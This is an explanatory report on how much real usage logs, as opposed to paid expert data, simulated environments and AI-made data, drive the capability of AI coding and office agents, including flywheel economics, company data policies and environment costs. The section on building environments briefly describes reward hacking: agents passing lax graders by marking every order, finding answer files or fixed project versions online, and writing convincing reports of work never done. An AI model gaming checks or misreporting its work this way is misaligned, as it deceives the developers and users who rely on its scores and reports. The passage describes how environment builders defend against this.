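# How much real usage data contributes to the capability of frontier AI agents

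## How agents are trained and where usage data could enter

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a code editor. Companies that offer agents to the public can record what users asked, what the agent did and how the users responded. Developers can train later agents on these records, which are called usage data or usage logs. People disagree about how much this improves the agents' capabilities. Developers can also improve agents using simulated tasks, paid experts, computing power and data written by AI models.

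How much usage data contributes to capability matters for competition. If more use yields more data, more data makes a better agent, and a better agent attracts more use, then a company with an early lead in users could turn it into a lasting lead in capability. People in the industry call this loop a data flywheel. If the data adds little, a rival with few users but enough money can catch up by other means.

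How much usage data contributes also matters for how AI might advance. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems cannot become good at most kinds of work inside a data centre, because only deployment across the economy produces the problems they need to practise on. On this view, large gains in ability would come after wide adoption, and Reed concludes that the growing policy focus on AI that companies use only internally may be misplaced. By contrast, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages would slow a very rapid advance but not stop it.

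### The stages of training

The example throughout is a small software bug. An online shop applies a discount twice if the customer reloads the checkout page, and someone wants an agent to fix it.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of material. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens of text and images for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). After pretraining, a model knows programming languages and has been trained on many descriptions of shops, discounts and bug reports, but on very few examples of an agent working through a repair. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that pretraining collections usually contain almost no agent interactions. Developers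 also tend to split the material into stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a software project with its history can run to hundreds of thousands.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining to fill the gap. The NVIDIA recipe uses whole code repositories, proposed code changes with their discussions, edit histories and the output of automated builds. A tenth of the mixture is agent traces, step-by-step records of agent sessions. At this stage, the training data might show how programmers elsewhere stopped a payment from going through twice.

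The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on worked examples. For the shop's bug, an example would be a trace of an agent searching for the discount code, opening the file, running the tests, making an edit and running the tests again. The model learns to reproduce only the agent's side of the trace. Singhal and colleagues found that training on the tools' replies as well made the finished agent worse. One good attempt at a task is enough to make a worked example.

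Reinforcement learning (RL) needs more. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe its parts. A training environment holds the shop's code as it stood before the repair, in a sandbox with the necessary tools. The task is a request to fix the bug. A grader, in this case a set of tests that fail until the discount applies only once, scores each attempt. The model then tries the task many times over, and each complete attempt is a rollout. In one training run that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes, each batch held 16 tasks with 64 rollouts apiece. A common method subtracts the average score of the group from the score of each attempt:

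advantage of attempt *i* = score of attempt *i* − average score of all attempts at the same task

If 16 of 64 repairs pass and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the steps in the successful repairs more likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

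Reinforcement learning is laborious because every rollout needs its own copy of the software, which the agent can alter and the system must then reset. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this work as separate from the training itself. But the model can surpass its examples because, as *SERA* (2026) points out, a model that learns from its own attempts is not limited by a teacher's ability.

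Real pipelines are more complicated than this outline. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super started from an older model and learned from a larger one over a trillion tokens. It then went through 65.4 billion tokens of midtraining on software work, two rounds of fine-tuning and several kinds of RL. A last step passed on the skills of specialist "teacher" models. The company Cursor built its coding agent Composer 2 from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, rather than pretraining one from scratch. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the pretraining on a mixture made up mostly of code, then applied RL.

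### Five kinds of data

The stages after pretraining use material from several sources, and the dispute over usage data is largely about which sources can replace which others.

| Kind of data | Who produces it | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Users and a deployed agent, during real work | Requests, the agent's steps, the users' replies and corrections | A reliable score and, in most cases, a saved starting state for a new attempt |
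| Artificial training environments | AI developers and specialist suppliers, often with help from AI agents | Fresh attempts and their scores, whenever a model runs in them | Real users, and any problem that the builders did not think of |
| Expert demonstrations | Skilled people, for pay | A good solution, step by step | The model's own mistakes and how to recover from them |
| Computer-use recordings | People at work whose screens a company captures, or buys captures of | Screen, clicks and keystrokes | The reasons behind the actions, and often any statement of the goal |
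| AI-made data | Other models, or earlier versions of the same one | Tasks, solutions or whole traces, in almost any quantity | Independent evidence that the content is correct or resembles what people want |

Public collections give an idea of what a usage log contains. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. It links each session to the code the developer kept. About 59% of the code that agents produced survived, and in sessions with the agent Claude Code, users interrupted or pushed back on half of all prompts. No other kind of data in the table records real users' dissatisfaction. However, the sample is a narrow group of early adopters, and *AgentLogs* (2026) adds that the way *SWE-chat* collected sessions favours those that ended well. *AgentLogs*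 itself covers 635,886 sessions, nearly all of them with GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

Developers use demonstrations and recordings because most work leaves no record of how it was done. In Forethought's example, an AI developer may have many finished financial models in spreadsheets but nothing that shows how an analyst builds one. Reed thinks this is normal outside programming, where the available text describes or comments on a task without recording its steps.

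These kinds of training material overlap. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes turning real code repositories, which are human work, into artificial environments. An existing model then made attempts in those environments, and these became AI-made training data for another model. *MintAct* (2026), on agents that operate a desktop computer, started from a small set of tasks that people had designed and generated the rest from them in repeated rounds.

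### Four ways a usage log can enter training

Suppose a programmer at the shop tells a deployed agent that the discount doubles when the page reloads and asks for a fix. The agent blocks reloading on the checkout page and reports success. The programmer objects that the server should check whether the order already has a discount. The agent undoes its edit, changes the server code and adds a test, and the programmer commits the result (saves it into the project).

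A developer could train a model to imitate the session. The developer would probably cut the opening mistake, because a model that learns to predict every step also learns the bad ones. The remaining repair may teach a weaker model a good deal, but it offers less to the model that produced it, which could already do the job once someone told it where to look.

The session can also provide rewards for training. The objection becomes a low score for the first edit, and the commit becomes a high score for the second. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor puts a version of its model in front of users, converts their responses into scores and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. This approach is appealing because it uses real users, who are much harder to simulate than the computers they direct. But a commit is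 only a rough measure of an edit's quality. Baumann and colleagues found that 65% of agents' code survived in sessions where the agent wrote almost all of it, compared with 56% where person and agent shared the writing, and they caution that the higher figure may only mean that people looked less closely.

The log can also be used to build a new task. Engineers, or agents working for them, restore the shop's code to its state before the session, keep the request and write tests for the doubled discount. They may add a user simulator, a model that plays the programmer and raises the objection about the server if a new agent repeats the original agent's mistake. The model in training can then make 64 attempts of its own, so what the original agent did hardly matters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a pipeline of this type. It uses coding sessions from employees and outside partners, filtered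 for tasks that were very complex or that the model did badly.

In public work, only a small share of recorded sessions become runnable tasks. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converted 109 of 11,260, or 0.97%. It dropped sessions with too little interaction or code-changing work, and those that depended on private credentials, live services or unrecoverable code. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) kept 206 of 8,866, partly because it required three usable tasks from each programmer. Both papers needed clean, repeatable tests and used sessions that other people had recorded. A company that runs the sessions on its own machines could save the starting state as it goes. DeepSeek's platform can already save a live sandbox session as a reusable environment, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), though DeepSeek uses this for sessions in which agents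 build environments.

Finally, logs can show developers what to fix. Reading a thousand of them together may reveal that the agent keeps treating symptoms on the page when the fault is on the server. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) is a public study of this kind, covering 20,574 real sessions. The developer can then commission new environments or demonstrations that target the weakness, without training the model on anything users wrote. Logs can also improve benchmarks. Cursor built its internal benchmark from its own engineers' sessions, and according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The requests are also far shorter and vaguer.

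A log that is very useful for one of these purposes can be useless for another. A session that the user abandoned in frustration is a poor example to imitate but very useful for finding a fault. A flawless session on an easy task is a good example to imitate, but the task teaches the model nothing in RL because every attempt succeeds and earns the same reward. Work on a live system with private passwords may never be turned into a training environment, but the user's reaction to it still provides a reward.

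It means little to say that a company "trained on user data" without specifying how the data entered training. Even data described as synthetic can draw on real use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits essentially all of the gains from the later training stages to better synthesized data and environments, but real sessions seeded part of that material, and failure reports from staff shaped it. Those sessions came from employees and volunteering partners, so a company can collect them without a large customer base.

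### Marginal value, and the difference between capability and fit

The useful quantity is therefore marginal value: the gain in capability from adding a given amount of one kind of data while all other inputs stay fixed. If *C* stands for capability, *U* for the usage data a developer already has and *X* for everything else, the marginal value of an extra amount Δ*U* is

*C*(*U* + Δ*U*, *X*) − *C*(*U*, *X*)

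A developer may have trained on a large volume of usage logs and still have gained almost nothing from them in this sense, if its training environments would have taught the same skills.

Singhal and colleagues ran a comparison close to this ideal, though their agent traces were mostly AI-generated. They midtrained two copies of one model on 100 billion tokens each, one with traces in the mixture and one without, then gave both identical fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, the version with traces solved 63.5% of tasks and the version without them solved 60.5%. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, at 25.1% to 18.5%. But the same model with no midtraining scored 22.9% there, so much of the apparent gain came from offsetting a loss caused by the other midtraining data. Results on that benchmark were also noisy. Because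 the traces replaced other data within a fixed budget, the experiment measures the effect of substituting traces for other data more than the effect of adding them.

The value of additional data depends on how much a developer already has. When the NVIDIA team extended midtraining on the full mixture, the first 100 billion tokens raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.4 points, and the next 400 billion raised it by 0.4. On a version of the test that covers several programming languages, most of the gain came after the first 100 billion tokens.

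Capability here means what an agent can do at all. It is separate from fit to users, which covers style, speed and preference, such as whether the agent explains itself briefly, leaves alone files it shouldn't change, and answers easy questions quickly. Cursor's developers trained for both. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes intelligence as the main goal of RL and lists additional rewards for coding style and communication, along with a length penalty that is strongest for wasted effort on easy tasks.

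Usage data directly measures how well an agent fits its users' needs, and reflects its capability only through that fit. In the live test that Jackson and colleagues report, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These are real product improvements, but finding out whether the new version could solve a problem the old one could not would take a test on fresh tasks with an independent grader. Wu and colleagues measure capability and fit separately, by scoring the finished code for the first and counting how often the simulated user had to correct the agent for the second.

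Fit and capability sometimes overlap. When the programmer at the shop insisted on a server-side check, that was partly a preference and partly the correct repair, and an agent that inferred it from a one-line request would have been both more capable and more agreeable. Fit also matters commercially, because an agent that is pleasant to use attracts more users, whose data can then improve its fit further. Usage data could therefore keep increasing an agent's market share while adding little to what it can do.

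## The view that deployment gives compounding gains

Some writers and developers think that real use teaches agents things they cannot learn from any other source. A stronger version adds that these gains compound through a data flywheel, so the most widely used agent keeps pulling further ahead. The weaker claim could be true without the stronger one. If every developer needs some real use but a modest amount is enough, deployment is essential but gives the market leader no growing advantage.

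### Reed's argument from practice

Reed argues in detail that agents need deployment. He or she disputes the expectation that AI systems, once they can do AI research, will improve their successors inside a data centre until AI outperforms people at everything. Reed thinks such systems would get better at benchmarks but only appear to get better at everything else.

Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise, and that skill in one area carries over poorly to others. Their abilities are oddly uneven, and a model could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each one as about a week's work by one engineer to correct one failure in a frontier model. Reed sees this as piecemeal patching, and argues that if reinforcement learning did spread skills widely,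 AI companies would have done more to demonstrate it by now. This is an argument from silence, and much of the rest of Reed's case depends on it, because an agent that could transfer its skills from code to contract negotiation would need far less practice at negotiating.

The next premise is that most of the material for practice does not exist. Text about most work leaves out the steps, so Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to bring AI to its current coding ability. In Reed's view, most other kinds of work still lack a record like the one the internet provided for code. Asking experts to write down what they do only partly solves this. According to Reboot's *Automation's appetite for human traces*, experts who explain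 their own judgment leave out much of it, along with the context that shaped it.

A common reply is that future models will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that this helps only where some examples exist.

Reed also doubts that developers could simulate the missing work, partly because they would struggle to tell whether a model was improving at it. Even in coding, Reed notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Reed is more tentative about the more fundamental reason, which is that people reveal what they want by what they buy, accept or refuse, and this information does not exist anywhere until someone makes them an offer. Even a very intelligent simulator would therefore have nothing to copy. Reed calls this economic argument Hayekian, after Friedrich Hayek, but credits Ludwig von Mises with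 making it first. Reed illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, in which weeks of solitary planning turn out to be worthless about five minutes after the other players start to act.

If agents need practice, and neither archives nor simulations can supply it, they have to get it by doing real work. Reed applies the same reasoning to the idea that AI researchers in a data centre could perfect a method of learning on the job before sending agents out. The researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one.

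The point about hidden preferences is strongest for work where success depends on other people's reactions, such as selling or negotiating. It is much weaker for the shop's discount bug, where a test can mostly show whether the agent succeeded. Reed accepts that coding and some legal, marketing and communications work are exceptions, because an AI company can be its own customer for them. So Cursor is training on live use in coding, the field where outside customers should be least needed if Reed is right.

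Reed also concedes that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras. That would be slow and expensive, but it would not require a large base of users. Logs of customers' sessions are therefore only one way to get the contact with real work that the argument depends on.

### Failures, users and "work data"

In Cotra and Narayanan's published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion by considering how agents fail. He argues that an agent can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so inside real organisations that are doing real tasks. Developers must wait for failures to happen, and people are reluctant to act as test subjects while the agent is still failing. The consequences of errors also matter. Narayanan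 found research tools, which produce a report, more useful than shopping agents, which take costly actions.

This would limit how fast every developer can progress, including the leader, and it does not imply that the leader's advantage grows. Narayanan also says that the idea would be undercut if skills transferred well from games to open-ended tasks, or if simulations became convincing enough. Ajeya Cotra, the other participant, worries that AI companies could build a very general and flexible system almost entirely through simulated environments and internal use of AI.

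Cursor's developers think the gap between simulation and real use is narrower. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated coding environments have worked very well, and that the main gap is in simulating the user, because a user simulator brings its own errors into training. A simulated programmer might have accepted the agent's decision to block reloading of the checkout page, and training would then have rewarded a bad repair. On this view, developers can build most of what an agent needs, and real use supplies the user's side of the interaction.

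*Agents Need Work Data* (Anjali and Judah, 2026) calls that side of the exchange "work data", defined as the record of a session in which someone pursues a long-running goal through active interaction, as opposed to background documents or the finished product. It includes instructions, the reasons for them, corrections, priorities, and the moment when an expert decides the work is good enough. At the shop, the useful items would be the programmer's objection, the explanation that the server should do the checking, and the decision to commit the second repair. Before agents, people rarely recorded such things in detail because they had little reason to.

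Anjali and Judah compare work data with the records of clicks, viewing time and off-site purchases that made Facebook's advertising so accurate. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an advertising system succeeds by predicting what people will do, and records of their past behavior are direct evidence of that. An agent has to find a repair that works, and knowing what the user prefers is only part of that task. Anjali and Judah acknowledge that their evidence consists of inferences from product decisions and published research, and they do not claim that work data explains all recent progress.

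### What companies collect, and from whom

AI companies act as if usage data is valuable. On 24 April 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began training by default on individual users' sessions with its coding assistant Copilot. The data it may collect includes prompts, the suggestions that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names, and how users move around a project. GitHub says that an earlier trial with Microsoft employees' data improved its models. The company does not train on private code that is only stored on its platform, but its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that GitHub can train on code from a private project if the user works on it with Copilot.

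Anthropic had made a similar change in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* asked individual users whether it could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions, and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose. If users agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI trains on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that shared content improves the models' general capabilities as well as their safety.

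All three companies exclude most of their business customers. The OpenAI list below draws on the company's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that GitHub exempts students and teachers.

| Company | Whose sessions it may train on | The user's choice | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | In, unless the user opts out | Copilot Business and Enterprise, enterprise-owned projects, students and teachers with free Copilot Pro |
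| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts | The user must allow or refuse | Claude for Work, Government and Education, and software built on Claude through its API (programming interface), including through Amazon and Google |
| OpenAI | Individual users of ChatGPT, the video tool Sora and the agent Operator | In, unless the user opts out | ChatGPT Enterprise, Business, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers, and API customers, unless the organisation opts in |

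Companies also pay people to review the logs. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several ChatGPT replies. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal details, though it acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. Smith (2025) described similar work for Meta, whose contractors said they often saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

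The ChatGPT programme combines problems supplied by users with judgments from paid contractors. According to the instruction guides that Cox saw, replies should be accurate, helpful, clear, natural and suitably warm. The contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Much of this concerns how well ChatGPT suits its users, and none of it shows whether an agent can complete harder tasks than before.

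A company's willingness to collect usage data is weak evidence that the data makes its agents more capable. The logs pass through its servers anyway, so storing them costs little, and a company unsure of their value has good reason to keep them in case they prove useful. Logs also have other uses, such as detecting scams and abuse, which Anthropic's terms mention. And companies have a reason to stress the benefits to their models, because they make these claims in notices that ask users to share their data, or at least not to opt out.

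The exclusions are more informative. If Reed is right, long sessions inside businesses should be among the most valuable training material, yet all three companies forgo most of them. They evidently expect to lose more by demanding the data than they would gain. That doesn't make the data worthless, because a company that insisted on training on its business customers' sessions might lose those customers to a rival that did not.

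### When gains compound

The best-known version of the compounding view comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) observes that an agent may pick up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends, whereas a human employee keeps improving for months. Agents lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. If developers achieved it, Patel argues, the result could look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one model would work in many jobs and pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy. It might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody improved the underlying algorithms further.

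Patel's later *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, predicts that returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. Companies would then feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June, and under continual learning a company would lose four months of experience to such a delay. Patel also expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who share their sessions, especially on difficult and economically important work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from businesses that refuse. Such a discount would be much better evidence of the data's value than a privacy policy, because it would put a price on the data.

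Whether the gains compound depends on how much capability rises with data and how much data rises with capability. Suppose that both follow power laws:

*C* = *X* × *U*ᵃ

*U* = *M* × *C*ᵇ

Here *C* is capability, *U* is usage data and *X* is everything else that makes an agent capable, such as compute and research. *M* stands for whatever brings in users apart from the agent's quality, such as a popular code editor in which the company can offer it. The exponents *a* and *b* set the strength of the two effects. An outside improvement of 1%, say from a better training method, first makes the agent 1% more capable. That brings in about *b*% more data, which adds about *ab*% to capability, which brings in more data again. The total effect, relative to the original improvement, is

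1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + (*ab*)³ + … = 1/(1 − *ab*), as long as *ab* is below 1

With illustrative values of *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 2, doubling the usage data raises capability by about 3.5%, and a 10% rise in capability brings in 21% more data. The product *ab* is 0.1, so the multiplier is about 1.11. An outside improvement of 10% becomes a total gain of about 11.2% once the loop has run its course, of which the loop contributes only about 1.2 percentage points.

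At *ab* = 0.5 the multiplier is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. Growth runs away only when *ab* reaches 1, because each round then adds at least as large a percentage as the one before. If *b* stays at 2, *a* would have to be 0.5, meaning that four times as much usage data would double capability with everything else unchanged. Capability has no natural unit, so neither exponent means much alone. Their product is more robust, because squaring the capability scale would double *a* and halve *b*, leaving *ab* the same.

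Under the same formula, deployment could be indispensable even if compounding were weak. With no usage data, *C* is zero however large *X* is, which is roughly the situation Reed describes. But if *a* is 0.05, a company that gets ten times as much usage as a rival for reasons unrelated to quality ends up only about 14% more capable, even after the loop has run. Its advantage lasts but stops growing, and the rival can cancel it with a 12% improvement from any other source.

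Patel expects more modest gains than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes agents that go out to work and bring what they learn back to a shared "hive mind", an idea Patel credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. But Patel also predicts diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and Patel doubts that the millionth would meet anything important that all the others had missed. Patel suspects that learning may follow a power law in the number of deployed agents, which is the form that the exponent *a* describes. Patel does not expect runaway gains for the first company to make progress on continual learning, because rivals would soon copy the method, and notes that earlier supposed flywheels, including engagement with chatbots, had done very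 little to reduce competition.

The model does not account for how long each loop takes, although a five-hour loop, like Cursor's, could matter far more than one that takes a year. It treats old data as equal to new data, whereas Jackson and colleagues want data from the current version of their model because older data makes training harder. It also assumes that the amount of useful data grows in proportion to how good the agent is, but a better agent makes fewer mistakes for users to correct. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

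Competition is missing too. When several agents are about equally good, a small improvement might win over many users, so *b* could be large for a while, but it would have to fall once one company had most of the market. Users also bring in revenue, which a company can spend on compute, researchers and training environments, so a popular agent could pull ahead of its rivals even if the company deleted every log. Growth in both users and capability therefore doesn't prove that usage data improved the agent.

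### What a rival can do about a lead in data

Economists have studied similar loops in older products. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete on price over many periods and improve their products by learning from customers. In the model, a product's value to a customer is its basic quality plus an amount that grows with the firm's past sales until more data adds nothing. Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning across users, as when Google Maps uses every driver's journey to predict traffic for all of them, and learning from a single user's data, as when a smart thermostat adapts to its owner.

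In Hagiu and Wright's model, when firms learn across users, a lead reinforces itself, so a firm that wins the market in one period keeps winning it. But the firm with more data does not necessarily win in the first place. Suppose an established product is worth 13 to customers and has reached its ceiling, while a newcomer's product is worth 11 now and would be worth 15 after one period of learning. The newcomer can sell at 2 below cost for one period to attract customers, then earn 2 above cost in every later period. In the model, it wins the market if it values a profit next period at least half as much as the same profit today. So a lead in data protects a company only if its rivals cannot learn more from their data, build a better product without it, or afford the early losses.

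Learning within one user instead makes switching harder, because a customer who leaves must start again with a product that has not adapted to them. Patel predicts this lock-in for agents, and compares switching to dismissing an employee who has months of knowledge of the business. Hagiu (2024) makes the same point in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* about language models that a provider customises for one company. What such a model learns does not pass into the provider's general model, so the provider may keep that customer more easily without gaining a more capable agent to offer anyone else.

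Hagiu and Wright are sceptical of the grander claims about the advantage data gives. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* quotes Hagiu's view that executives who expect customer data to give them an unbeatable advantage are usually wrong. In his lecture slides, Hagiu explains why this advantage is easier to overcome than that of a marketplace or social network. A rival to eBay needs buyers and sellers to move together, while a rival that lacks data can buy it, use public collections or open models, or develop better algorithms. The loop is also expensive to run when usage doesn't clearly show what people value, because the company must then ask users or pay people to interpret the data, as OpenAI does with its contractors. Hagiu makes an exception for companies with truly unique customer data, which he considers rare. If Reed is right, records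 of real work could qualify, unless rivals can buy or build a good enough substitute.

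## The view that paid experts and purpose-built environments drive progress

AI developers pay specialist companies for substitutes for records of real work: practice tasks, worked examples and grading standards that skilled people make to order. Many people in the industry think these purchases explain most of the recent progress in agents. In their view, a developer with no bookkeepers as customers can still build an agent that is good at bookkeeping if it hires enough bookkeepers to produce this material.

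### Patel's case for expert data

Dwarkesh Patel's predictions about continual learning concern agents that do not exist yet. His *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) gives a different explanation for the capability of existing agents. Patel sees little sign that models have improved in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent. Developers have instead given them more and better examples, and have used computing power to produce still more.

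Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. DeepSeek trained its model on 45 trillion tokens, some of them images, which is about 225,000 times as many. The gap remains after pretraining. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but Patel thinks a model needs something close to that.

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data, but it only works if the model already succeeds sometimes, so experts must first show it how to do the task. Patel points to job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. If 300 experts each worked 100 hours at $100 an hour, one skill would cost $3 million before computing costs, and $10 billion would pay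 for about 3,300 such skills.

A larger model might need fewer examples, but Patel argues that size cannot close the gap. The argument uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ʳ + *B*/*D*ˢ

Here *L* is the error, *N* the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* are, and *A* and *B* are constants. The study estimated *r* at about 0.34 and *s* at about 0.28. When a developer divides its computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is *s*/*r*, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the total error. The developer would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel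 rounds this to ten, compared with a human advantage of thousands or millions. However, the formula describes pretraining and is little help in estimating how many examples a pretrained model needs to learn bookkeeping.

Patel does not think the inefficiency matters much commercially, because a developer pays to teach a skill once and then sells it across billions of sessions. This works best for common tasks. Patel expects jobs full of unfamiliar problems to take longer to automate, and would bet on higher demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

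Patel and Reed both think that models become good at what they practise and not much else. Patel thinks paid people can supply that practice, but Reed doubts it. Hiring hundreds of experts may make up for what each one leaves out, because they will not all leave out the same things. They may still all omit whatever their profession takes for granted.

*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks existing algorithms could automate white-collar work given enough of the right data. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused collection of training material, custom tasks and environments. DePue also thinks extra data becomes more valuable as agents improve, because a dataset that takes an agent from doing 99% of a job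 to doing all of it may let a company automate the job completely.

The best historical evidence comes from OpenAI. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the company built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Eighteen months of gains therefore came from later training. But OpenAI was also increasing the computing power it spent on reinforcement learning, so this history doesn't show how much of the gains came from the tasks and how much from the added compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also disputes what Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says drove the progress.

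### How builders make an environment

Suppose the online shop has fixed its discount bug and now wants an agent to find every order that received the discount twice and enter the lost revenue in its accounts. Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected strong growth in environments for this kind of office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

Someone who knows bookkeeping first chooses a task that is common, valuable and difficult for current models. Engineers then build copies of the shop's order system and accounting software and fill them with invented customers, because thousands of attempts would wreck live records. The copies vary a lot in quality. One researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that many builders have an AI model throw together a buggy website that is useless for training. The better copies can work together. Kourabi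 and Patel describe connecting a copy of the chat program Slack to a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can message the agent partway through the task and ask for something different.

The next part is the grader, which in this example could be a program that opens the accounts after each attempt and checks that the agent found the right 37 orders, entered the correct total and changed nothing else. Scale AI, which sells environments, has its graders inspect the state of the software in this way because an agent can write a convincing report of work it never did.

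The builders then look for ways the agent could cheat. If the grader checks only that the 37 orders are among those the agent marked, the agent can pass by marking every order in the system. It might also find a file containing the answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen coding agents look up a solution online, or open a later version of the project that already had the bug fixed. Such reward hacking was their most consistent concern, and one founder said a grader takes many rounds of checking before it is sound.

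Last, the builders set the difficulty by having a current model attempt the task repeatedly. If it never succeeds, the task may be very hard or impossible, so a second expert tries it without seeing the answer. The model should succeed at least occasionally on most tasks, but one interviewee suggested including some that it never solves, because they become learnable as the model improves. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of attempts. Because tasks stop being useful as the model improves, a developer that wants further progress has to keep making or buying harder ones.

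Software can do much of this work for programming tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects. Its makers kept changes that fixed a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the tests were then run automatically. At least one test had to fail before the change, and every failing test had to pass after it, without any other test breaking. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original changes. Another method, SWE-smith, starts from working software and uses a model or a simple program to insert bugs. Neither method needs usage logs or experts paid by the task, but both depend on code that programmers have already written and tested.

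### Prices and budgets

Barber and Denain gathered their prices around the start of 2026. Kan and colleagues give newer figures for coding tasks, as does Xu Chao in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis podcast from July 2026.

| Item | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
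| One task, early 2026 | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One decent coding task, mid-2026 | $5,000 or more | Kan and colleagues |
| One top coding task, mid-2026 | Over $10,000 | Xu |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize's estimate, in Barber and Denain |

One office environment can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, and developers can reuse the copies for later models.

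The cost of compute also weakens the case for buying cheap tasks. With $2,400 of compute, a $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The $2,000 task therefore costs about 1.7 times as much overall, and it is the better purchase if the model learns more than 1.7 times as much from it. This may help explain why developers now pay so much for the hardest tasks. According to Kan and colleagues, Mechanize pays engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, or about $8,000 in wages per task.

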